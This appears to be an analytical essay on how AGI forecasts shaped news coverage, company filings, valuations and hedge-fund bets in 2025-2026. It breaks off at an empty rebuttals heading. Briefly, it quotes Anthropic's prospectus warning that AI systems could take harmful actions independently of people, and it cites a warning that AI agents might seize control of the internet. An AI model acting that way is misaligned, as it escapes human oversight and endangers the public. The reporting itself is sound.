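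In October the New York Times featured two men long associated with warnings about AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, appeared on a podcast on October 1, and Daniel Kokotajlo appeared in a magazine article on October 26. Torres (2026) objects to both pieces in *The Media Is Failing Us*. Torres, who once belonged to the same intellectual movement as the two men, says that many journalists know little about its beliefs or its part in starting the race to build superintelligence. This background is useful to readers, but it doesn't show that a particular forecast is wrong.

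By November, forecasters and surveys were themselves the subject of news stories, as in Croxton's article about Sentinel's earlier date and Sandle's about researchers who wanted to slow or stop AI development. Nobody has yet counted the autumn's articles, so it is unclear how common such stories were.

The year's events supported Roose's predictions more than his critics' views. He had predicted that a company would claim AGI in 2026 or 2027 and that an argument over definitions would follow, and both happened in September. Marcus had written that AI was a "long, long, long way" from matching the originality of top scientists, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 18 months later. Read had seen evidence that progress was slowing, but it then sped up. The dates in the original dispute remain unsettled, because Klein's two to three years run until March 2028. Read was right about the term "AGI",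 however, since neither Brockman nor Huang explained what they meant by it.

Hashim's case for taking the possibility seriously also looks stronger than it did in 2024, when he reported that many insiders expected AGI within two years. Whether they were right by December 2026 depends on the definition, but AI had become important enough to justify the extra reporters he wanted. In September, Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. This objection is stronger against insiders' predicted dates than against their claims about unreleased models, which METR's assessment of Anthropic supported.

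That assessment also showed the limits of better sourcing. METR was the kind of informed outsider that both camps wanted reporters to consult, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. The AI Futures Project also based its new forecast dates mainly on METR's work, so a reader who saw an article about each could easily have taken them for independent warnings.

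## How AGI enters company statements, filings and analysts' notes

Investors read the same news about AGI as everyone else, but they also follow earnings calls, regulatory filings and research notes, which few other people do. In these sources, companies and analysts turn claims about what machines can do into estimates of future earnings.

### From a forecast to a valuation

An investor who wants to value AGI has to estimate how much revenue it would bring, how much a company must spend on data centres to earn that revenue, and what the resulting profits are worth today. OpenAI raised money in April 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, and Belsunces Gonçalves writes that the explicit objective was to fund AGI research. Its backers could have invested without thinking AGI was likely.

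Suppose people earn $30 trillion a year for work they do at a computer. If AGI arrives, then in ten years AI does half of that work at a fifth of the price, which creates a market of $3 trillion, and the company wins a third of it. Revenue of $1 trillion at a 30% profit margin gives a yearly profit of $300 billion. Without AGI, the company sells useful software and makes $20 billion a year. If investors will then pay 26 times yearly profit for the company, and want a return of 10% a year for waiting, it is worth today

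26 × profit / 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 10 × profit

That is $3 trillion with AGI and $200 billion without it. If p is the chance of AGI, the estimated value in billions of dollars is

V = 3,000p + 200(1 − p)

| Chance of AGI | Estimated value | Part of the value that comes from AGI | Value after spending $150 billion on data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 billion | None | $50 billion |
| 5% | $340 billion | 44% | $190 billion |
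| 10% | $480 billion | 63% | $330 billion |
| 20% | $760 billion | 79% | $610 billion |

Giving AGI a 10% chance more than doubles an analyst's estimate, and nearly two-thirds of the new total comes from an outcome the analyst does not expect.

The last column adds capital spending. Suppose the company can profit from AGI only if it first spends $150 billion on extra data centres, and is worth $200 billion if it doesn't. If the chance of AGI is 10%, the spending is worthwhile, because the company's expected value after the spending is $330 billion. At 5% it is not. Whether the company spends $150 billion therefore depends on a small disagreement about a probability that nobody can measure, and even an analyst who puts the chance at 10% thinks the company will probably waste the money.

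Each year of delay also takes about 9% off the AGI part of the value. An investor who believed the October 2026 headline that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved AGI from 2027 to 2034 would have cut that part almost in half. He had actually announced a delay of less than three years, in January, which justified a cut of at most a quarter.

The profit margin is an even weaker point in the calculation, because AGI could arrive on time and still disappoint shareholders. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) quotes Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, who thinks competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could make them like Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are less profitable than Google or Apple. With a margin of 3% instead of 30%, the AGI outcome is worth $300 billion, and a 10% chance of it adds only $10 billion to the estimate.

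### What executives say on earnings calls

Executives talk about AI's future benefits far more than its past ones. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls from 5,198 listed US companies between 2000 and 2025. The researchers extracted every sentence that contained a word such as "productive" or "efficiency", together with the sentences on either side. A small language model then labelled each one by whether it involved AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the speaker was describing the past, the present or the future. The model also removed irrelevant sentences, such as those about a "productive meeting", which left about 911,000.

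Almost none of executives' sentences about productivity mentioned AI before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but roughly 15% did by the end of 2025. About 95% of the sentences that mentioned AI referred to future gains, compared with about three-quarters of the others. Executives were also more positive when they mentioned AI, describing productivity as rising in 95% of those sentences and 75% of the rest.

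The optimism is weak evidence, because executives rarely tell shareholders that an expensive new tool has slowed their staff. It is more informative that executives talked about the future as much in 2025 as in 2023, since they should have had more results to report by then if the promises of 2023 had come true. This fits Van Lente's theory that people respond to an old promise by making a new one, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies kept adopting new tools and had not yet seen the benefits. National statistics cannot settle the matter. A standard measure of US productivity grew only 0.07% in the year to March 2026, but the study's transcripts end before the much stronger models of 2026.

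The San Francisco Fed (2026) classed a company as "AI positive" if its calls were unusually favourable about AI, and found that the share of such companies rose from near zero in 2016 to almost 25% by the third quarter of 2025. By then their investment was growing substantially faster than that of other listed companies. The talk may not have caused the spending, however. The group included Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, and a company already building data centres has good reason to speak well of AI.

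The financial data company FactSet uses a simpler method and counts the calls on which anyone says "AI", so a passing mention counts as much as an hour of discussion. Estrada (2025) reported 306 such calls by companies in the S&P 500 index that autumn, a record at the time (*Earnings calls citing ‘AI’ surge in 2025 as ‘uncertainty’ mentions fade*). Butters (2026) counted 331 the following winter (*More Than 65% of S&P 500 Earnings Calls for Q4 Cited “AI”*) and 337 in spring (*Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*), about twice the five-year average of 164.

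Shares in the companies that mentioned AI in autumn 2025 had risen by an average of 13.9% since the start of the year, compared with 5.7% for the others. Estrada notes that 95% of information technology companies mentioned AI, so the comparison is partly between technology shares and other shares. It therefore does not show that mentioning AI raises a share price.

### How often companies mention AGI itself

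These studies count mentions of "AI", a term that also covers software that sorts invoices. Companies write about AGI much less often. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) searched documents filed with the US securities regulator, the SEC, from January 2023 to mid-October 2026. It looked for "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" and three variants of "superintelligence", and counted a company only if the company was discussing its own risks, products, strategy, spending, investments or contracts. That rule matters because a plain search for "AGI" also finds adjusted gross income, a tax term, and Alamos Gold, a mining company with the ticker AGI.

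The search found 29 companies that used AGI terms, 21 of which had started after June 2025. Fourteen described AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk. Of the annual reports that 515 large companies filed in 2026, 437 mentioned AI, but only Meta's used any of the AGI terms. FactSet's 337 calls are therefore not evidence that big companies expect AGI.

The term's rarity in filings could mean that most executives do not expect AGI soon, that their lawyers dislike a term with no agreed definition, or that companies whose business has little to do with AI see no reason to mention it. The count covers only filings, so executives may have used the term more freely on calls.

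In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that superintelligence was coming "sooner rather than later", although probably in years rather than quarters. Axios put the prediction and the rise in Meta's share price in one headline, *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). Meta had also just reported better earnings than Wall Street expected, which could explain the whole rise.

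### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a deal worth billions of dollars between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on what AGI meant. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it "some of our pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI built AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording from then on and points out that the definition in OpenAI's Charter was too loose to decide who owned what.

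The $100 billion profit test came from a 2023 agreement, whose details The Information published in December 2024. The figure was roughly the maximum total profit that OpenAI owed its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

This definition, which people have mocked, solved a problem for Microsoft. Without it, OpenAI's board could have announced AGI at any time and left its largest backer with nothing to sell. The definition let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI could afford to pay the early investors in full, but it also meant that the test no longer measured intelligence. In the valuation example, a company whose AI helped to do half the world's computer work at a 3% margin would earn $30 billion a year and take more than three years to reach a total of $100 billion, while a less capable system with no competitors might reach it sooner.

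After Microsoft and OpenAI added an expert panel to their agreement in October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft made the AGI clause irrelevant. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. The Decoder and Willison both concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

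The change also made both companies easier to value. Under the old contract, an analyst estimating Microsoft's income from OpenAI had to guess when a panel might declare that AGI existed. Under the new one, the analyst needs only a revenue forecast and the dates in the contract. Even with billions of dollars at stake and ample legal help, the two companies had found it easier to agree on dates and a cap than to keep depending on a definition of AGI.

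### Jensen Huang's declarations

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train many leading AI models, twice declared in 2026 that AGI had been achieved, using a different test each time. In March he made the claim to the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to Roytburg, the test in that conversation was whether AI could create a company worth $1 billion. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* adds that he cited the popularity of AI agents. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, countered that recent research papers had concluded the opposite and proposed new ways to measure progress.

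In his post on X on Sunday, September 6, Huang cited a number of chips instead of the billion-dollar company. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Huang had deleted an earlier post that put the number at 300,000. TechRadar also ran the headline *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*.

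Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, because Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which buy more of them when they believe they are close to AGI. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion and forecast $108 billion for the next quarter. The incentive does not make Huang's claim false, but it is a good reason to reject the view of Hunter Horsley, a cryptocurrency executive, who called Huang the "most credible referee".

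Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, had done so, "it's a hypothetical". Halperin was surer that AGI had not arrived. That weekend he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he had supervised it for three hours. He was not using Astra, so his experiment is weak evidence about what Astra can do.

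Some people looked to the stock market to judge the claims. In March, Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% after the podcast. On September 8, the first trading day after the post, they fell 2%, while SoftBank rose 2% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. Nvidia's falls could mean that investors did not believe Huang, or that they had believed in AGI all along and the share price already reflected it. Luria instead thought that Astra had made OpenAI the leader for the first time in about a year, so traders bought the companies that depend most on OpenAI and sold Nvidia shares to pay for them.

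A single day's price move cannot show which of these is right. Suppose Nvidia's daily moves have a standard deviation of 2% and follow a normal distribution. The shares will then move by at least 2% on about one day in three, and by more than 0.3% on almost nine days in ten, with or without a declaration. If such declarations moved the price by 1% on average, the effect would be two standard errors from zero only after about 16 of them (2% / √16 = 0.5%), and Huang has made three by Fortune's count.

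The timing makes the September move even harder to interpret. Astra had been on the market since Thursday, Greg Brockman had already announced "the AGI era", and Tuesday's prices reflected all the news from a long holiday weekend. Worries about CoreWeave's debt had depressed its shares for months, so a strong product from OpenAI could have lifted them even without talk of AGI. It is also unclear whether AGI's arrival should raise or lower Nvidia's shares. Halperin argues that real interest rates would be a better signal, because fast growth would raise them and so reduce what future profits are worth today.

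### Anthropic's prospectus

A company about to sell shares to the public has to be more careful than Huang, who could post a claim about AGI, delete it and post another version. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, describes powerful AI both as the company's business and as a danger to it. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put that section at 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's.

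Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business".

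Dario Amodei had warned in September that in six to 12 months AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet using a swarm of agents. The risk factors that Ortutay quotes are just as hedged but give no dates.

Securities law explains much of this difference, because predicting a date for AGI carries more legal risk in a prospectus than in an interview. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the filing, or a misleading omission, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Investors who sue over an interview generally have to prove that the speaker lied or was reckless. Listed companies have some legal protection for forecasts if they add suitable warnings, which is why earnings calls usually begin with a disclaimer. That protection does not cover an initial public offering.

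The same law encourages long lists of dangers, because leaving one out could lead to a lawsuit and including it takes only a few lines. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, published before the filing, included an imagined risk factor offering "no guarantee" that the company's products would not "precipitate the collapse of civilization". The filing's actual wording is similar. It shows that Anthropic and its lawyers thought the risk worth disclosing, but not whether they put the chance at 10% or one in a million.

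The rules also apply before a filing becomes public. When Anthropic announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft, it cited the SEC rule that allows such notices and said little more than that it had not yet set a price or number of shares. The SEC also acts against "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of annual reports, cites the SEC's case against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, for misleading statements about an AI product. Regulators can check claims about what a product does today much more easily than forecasts of AGI.

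News reports made the prospectus sound more apocalyptic than it was. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) put "existential risk to humanity" directly below its headline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a reporter can pick one alarming sentence out of 69,800 words. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that a prospectus covers harm to shareholders but little of the harm to anyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

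Anthropic's plans and spending commitments show what it expects from powerful AI more clearly than its warnings about what AI could do. Mowshowitz says the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at that rate it would take almost 12 years to bring in $800 billion. But revenue had grown 45% in three months, and if it kept growing that fast, the total would pass $800 billion in the eighth quarter after that. The commitments leave Anthropic needing that growth, whether or not AI improves as fast as it hopes.

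### Share columns and professional research

Columns for private investors move quickly from AGI to a share price. *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (Duprey, 2026) covered Huang's September post for the investing site 24/7 Wall St. while markets were still closed. It calls the post Huang's "most provocative statement of the AI cycle", and its first sentence has a "price prediction" tag for Nvidia between the company's name and Huang's. A reader who follows the article from the declaration to the share price skips the valuation: how much revenue AGI would bring, who would receive it, at what margin, and how much of it investors have already paid for.

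The Motley Fool, which also writes for private investors, counted filings carefully but interpreted the count less carefully. Its analyst Asit Sharma said that the lack of an agreed definition of AGI "underscores the magnitude of its potential impact". Disagreement over the definition is not evidence of how much AGI will matter, and it makes any estimate of the impact harder to check. The headline refers to "big companies", although only seven of the 29 companies were in the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq-100. The article then spread beyond investors, and Y100, a country music station in San Antonio, ran it on its website.

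Professional research is more likely to break a claim into parts that a client can check. Luria is a "sell-side" analyst, which means he works for a firm that helps sell shares and publishes research for its clients. He explained the September share moves by asking which companies depended on OpenAI, and his explanation would hold whether or not Astra was AGI. Sell-side analysts can have conflicts of interest, because their employers may want business from the companies they cover. But their clients can check an estimate of next quarter's revenue against the reported figure, which they can't do with a claim that AGI has arrived.

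In a note published before Anthropic's prospectus, PitchBook (2026), a research firm that does not sell shares, gave the company's governance a score of 8.0. It said the prospectus could move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, and listed the unknowns that would decide it, including whether the founders would have control. It also said it would lower another score if Anthropic showed no credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, filed in October, a special class of shares lets the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely.

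## Two essays that moved markets: "Situational Awareness" and "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"

Two of the most influential arguments about AI and money came from outside the banks' research departments. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay arguing that AGI could well arrive by 2027, and started a hedge fund to profit from that prediction. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a story in which AI works as promised and ruins the economy. Share prices fell the day after it was published.

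### The argument for AGI by 2027

Aschenbrenner makes his case in the essay's first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, by "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The argument has five steps.

1. GPT-2, from 2019, had roughly the abilities of a preschooler, and GPT-4, from 2023, had those of a smart high-school student.
2. Between the two, "effective compute" grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, or between about 30,000 and a million times. This measure combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods, so a method that needs half the computing counts as a doubling.
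3. Computing power and efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2 times. By the end of 2027, effective compute should grow about 100,000 times again.
4. Developers would also remove obvious handicaps, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". The chatbots of 2024 had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and answered almost without thinking. Without these limits they would be more like remote colleagues.
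5. A second jump as large as the first would turn the smart student into an expert who could do the work of an AI researcher. This is what Aschenbrenner means by AGI.

Millions of automated researchers could then fit a decade of progress in methods into a year or less, so he expected superintelligence soon afterwards.

The third step is less certain than it looks. Aschenbrenner's best guess was that efficiency would improve by two orders of magnitude. He thought two more from computing power were "very likely", which makes four in total, or a 10,000-fold increase. A 100,000-fold increase would need a third order of magnitude from computing power, and therefore a cluster of chips costing over $100 billion. He called that only "plausible".

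The fifth step is weaker still, because a trend in effective compute measures the inputs to a model rather than its abilities. The trend doesn't imply that another increase of the same size would take a model from the level of a student to that of a researcher, and Aschenbrenner admits that the comparison with children is "highly imperfect". Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the essay's claim rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

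Aschenbrenner warned that "the error bars are large" and that progress could stall if developers ran out of training data. But the chapter moves from calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" to stating that "We are on course for AGI by 2027", and the second claim spread more widely. Two years later, *基金神童折戟对人工智能泡沫意味着什么？* (Cassidy, 2026), a New Yorker column in Chinese translation, summarised the essay as asserting that AI would reach human intelligence in 2027 and superintelligence by 2030.

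### From an essay to a hedge fund

In early coverage, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) cautioned that Aschenbrenner had a financial stake in AI as an investor and that his view of AGI was a minority one in the industry. Even so, Ivanka Trump praised the essay on social media, and national security officials passed it around. According to Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into…* (2025), one AI governance expert thought Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Some AI safety researchers were angrier because they felt he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch.

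Aschenbrenner described his new company as "an investment firm focused on AGI". Its first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if AGI "were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x". One investor asked why he had not chosen venture capital, the usual way to back young technology companies. Aschenbrenner replied that AGI would affect the world economy so much that only the largest and most liquid markets would let him profit fully.

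The fund, also called Situational Awareness, mostly bought shares in companies that supply AI developers, and bet against companies it expected AI to hurt. By mid-2025 it held stakes in the chipmakers Intel and Broadcom, the power company Vistra, and Core Scientific, a former Bitcoin miner with data centres. Goldman (2026) reported in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that the fund's largest disclosed holding early in 2026 was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells.

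The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, and Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, lists gains of 33% and 56% in the next two quarters and 439% in the first half of 2026. These returns would have turned $100 at the start of 2025 into about $1,640 by the end of June 2026.

Success also gave Aschenbrenner's opinions weight with other investors. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025 and technology shares fell, a large technology fund reportedly held on to its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." Aschenbrenner's friend Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, told Goldman that this influence was part of the purpose, since people in finance listen to a man who stakes his own money on a forecast. The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* adds that investors searched the fund's regulatory filings for shares to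 copy. Those filings omitted its bets against companies and its foreign holdings, so anyone who relied on them copied only part of the strategy.

### The losses of July 2026

In July 2026 traders began to doubt that investment in AI data centres would bring clear returns. Shares in memory-chip makers and other AI suppliers fell about 30%, while the software shares that Aschenbrenner's fund had bet against rose. The fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). Its banks issued margin calls, demanding more collateral because the assets behind its loans had lost value. The fund sold shares to meet the calls, which pushed prices down further, and rival traders who had worked out what it owned bet on more forced sales. Aschenbrenner compared the process to a bank run.

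On July 30 Citadel, the hedge fund founded by Ken Griffin, bought most of the public portfolio for more than 10% below market value. Aschenbrenner paid off the lenders and kept his private holdings, including a stake in Anthropic. His fund had lost 67% in a month. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct* notes that days earlier he had reported the 439% gain and invited investors to put in new money.

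Reports of the fund's size differ. NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* says assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion. 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026) puts the peak at about $40 billion. CTech, citing Reuters, describes a roughly $16 billion portfolio of public shares that lost 67%. A fund with $10 billion left after losing 67% would have started with about $30 billion, so the $45 billion may include borrowed money, or the figures may be rough. The dollar loss could be from $11 billion to the $35 billion in the Free Press headline.

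The reported borrowing is also hard to reconcile with the losses. A fund that borrowed three dollars for each dollar of its own and put it all into such shares would have lost all its capital in a 25% fall. The actual fund survived a larger fall, so it had probably borrowed that heavily against only part of its holdings, or sold some of them early.

A small example shows why the borrowing mattered more than the forecast. Suppose investors put $100 into a fund, which borrows $300 and buys 400 shares at $1 each. The bank requires the investors' equity to be at least 20% of the portfolio's value, and the fund sells shares to repay debt whenever the equity falls below 20%. The share price then falls 10% three times.

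| Share price | Portfolio | Debt | Investors' money | Shares the fund must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $400 | $300 | $100 | None |
| $0.90 | $360 | $300 | $60 | $60 worth |
| $0.81 | $270 | $240 | $30 | $120 worth |
| $0.73 | $135 | $120 | $15 | $60 worth |

A 27% fall in the share price has cost investors 85% of their money. After the last sale, the fund has $75 worth of shares and $60 of debt. If the manager was right and the price later climbs to $2, the shares will be worth about $206, which leaves investors with $146 after the debt is repaid. Without borrowing, they would have had $200. If the fund had instead sold all its shares at the bottom for 10% less than the market price, it would have raised $121.50, repaid $120 of debt and had $1.50 left when the recovery began.

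How much to borrow depends on how sure an investor is. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly rule gives the amount of investment that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a portfolio of shares it is approximately

f = (expected yearly return − interest rate) / (yearly volatility)²

where f is the value of the shares divided by the investor's own money. A fund that borrows three dollars for each dollar has f = 4. If its shares have a volatility of 50% a year, the rule supports that much borrowing only when they should return 100% a year more than the interest on the loan. At 25%, f is 1 and the fund should borrow nothing. Someone who thinks AGI is close and that the market has ignored it might well expect 100%, so overconfidence about a date can turn directly into debt.

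### What the returns show about the forecast

The fund's gains and losses are weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2027. The fund mostly owned companies that profit from others' spending on AI, whether or not it leads to AGI. Some of its luck had even less to do with the essay. It held about $459 million of options on Intel, whose shares rose after the US government and Nvidia invested in the company. Much of the July fall came from worries about returns on data centres and from the fund's own forced sales.

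The holdings also rose and fell together. An investor who makes 30 unrelated bets and wins most of them has probably shown skill, but 30 shares that all depend on AI spending are closer to one bet. Anyone who judged Aschenbrenner by his returns would have rated him highly in June and poorly in August, although his forecast had not changed.

His predictions are better evidence. The New Yorker's Stephen Witt, quoted by Varun, credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget, that traditional software companies would struggle and that AI would beat people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, judged three of his main predictions to be on track, but found that he was clearly wrong to predict that openly available models would fall far behind.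 It left open whether AGI would arrive by 2027. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found another miss. Aschenbrenner had warned against building the most important data centres in the Gulf states and expected the US government to take over the AI companies, but the government instead authorised the export of advanced chips to the Gulf.

AGI by 2027 looks much more likely than it did when Axios called it a minority view. AI now does a large part of AI companies' research and programming, which is close to the test Aschenbrenner set for AGI. The rest of his forecast could still come true by the end of 2027.

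### The letter of November 2026

On November 24 Aschenbrenner sent investors a 167-page letter. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports the third-quarter loss after fees and a gain of 88.5% for the year to September. Someone who invested $100 in January had about $189 by the end of September, but $100 invested at the end of June had fallen to $35.

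The letter made bolder predictions about dates than the essay did. Dina (2026) quotes its forecast in the headline, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, and adds that the fund no longer borrows or bets against shares. According to 凤凰网, Aschenbrenner expects Anthropic's Claude models to automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. He concedes that he assumed the curve behind those dates rather than fitting it to data. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of over $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He suggests they could reach that figure if 50,000 companies each spent $20 million a year on AI. That would total $1 trillion, but the calculation doesn't show that so many companies would pay that much.

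*爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) sets out Aschenbrenner's reasoning. He infers from METR's assessment of Anthropic that overall AI progress is running at 1.5 to 2 times its old pace, though METR's own range for the speed-up began at 1.1. His fund's model then projects that 2027 will bring two to six years of progress at the 2024 rate, with a median of three. The AI Futures Project's November forecast relied on the same assessment, so the two forecasts are not independent.

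Aschenbrenner gains if people believe this forecast. Anthropic had been his fund's largest private investment, worth almost 15 times what the fund paid in early 2025. His wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. But the fund was not accepting new money, so the letter was not an immediate sales pitch. It reached the public only because a stock analyst posted it online. Elon Musk joked that the fund should rename itself "Lack of Situational Awareness". A few hours later he wrote that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence, but that the timing of an investment matters a lot when prices are so volatile.

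The economic historian Charles Kindleberger divided speculative manias into five stages: a new development that excites investors, a boom, euphoria, distress and collapse. Cassidy thought the July losses might be a sign that AI was moving from euphoria to distress, because a heavily indebted star had fallen while share indexes were still setting records. AI shares did fall again in October, but investors bought Anthropic's shares in a record public offering the next month, so it is too early to say whether Cassidy was right.

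### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research had become the most popular finance newsletter on Substack after spotting investments in AI and weight-loss drugs early. On Sunday, February 22, 2026, it published an essay written with the investor Alap Shah in the form of a memo from June 2028. OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* reproduces the preface, which describes the piece as "a scenario, not a prediction" and considers what would happen if optimism about AI proved right and "that's actually bearish", meaning bad for share prices.

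*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the essay's scenario. AI agents become good enough to replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies dismiss staff and spend some of the savings on more AI, which lets them dismiss more. The essay calls this a spiral with no natural brake. People who have lost good salaries spend less, which hurts the companies that sell to them and gives those companies a reason to cut costs too. Output still rises, but the essay calls it "Ghost GDP" because the income goes to the owners of computing power rather than to ordinary shoppers.

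The damage then spreads to lenders. Borrowers with excellent credit stop paying their mortgages in a $13 trillion market. Companies use AI to build their own software instead of buying subscriptions, so software companies that private-equity firms bought with borrowed money default on billions of dollars of debt. By June 2028, US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38%.

### Whether the essay caused the fall

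On Monday, February 23, IBM's shares fell nearly 13% and shares in KKR, a private-equity group, fell 9%. Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that 16 million people read "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on the social network X and that at least a dozen news outlets covered it by the end of the day. Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, shared it with the comment, "And you think I'm bearish." Bloomberg wrote in *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) that the week's dip may have been the first caused in part by a "self-published work of fiction."

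"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" may partly explain the fall in share prices, but IBM's shares had a more direct reason to drop. The same day, Anthropic announced that its Claude Code tool could help companies modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many businesses run on IBM mainframes. Investors were also reacting to new worldwide tariffs, announced by President Trump after the Supreme Court struck down earlier ones the previous Friday. Wall Street had already had several sell-offs over AI in the past year.

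KKR's fall is better evidence of the essay's influence, because KKR lends to companies and owns an insurer, and the essay described defaults spreading from software companies to lenders and insurers. An event study would test this by subtracting the movement expected from the market as a whole. If KKR usually moves by 1.5% for each 1% move in the market, a 1% market fall would leave 7.5 points of a 9% fall unexplained. A researcher would then compare companies that the essay named with similar ones that it did not. A large gap would suggest that the essay had an effect, but a small gap would not rule one out, since readers could apply the same argument to a company's competitors. Zendesk, one of the essay's examples, is privately owned, so it has no share price to compare.

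Investors could have reacted to the essay without believing it. If they had given a 38% market fall a 1% chance before reading it and a 3.5% chance afterward, that would justify a drop of about 1% in the index (0.025 × 38% = 0.95%). The same reasoning can't explain IBM's 13% fall. Even if the scenario would make IBM's shares worthless, investors would have had to raise the scenario's probability by 13 percentage points in a day.

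### The rebuttals

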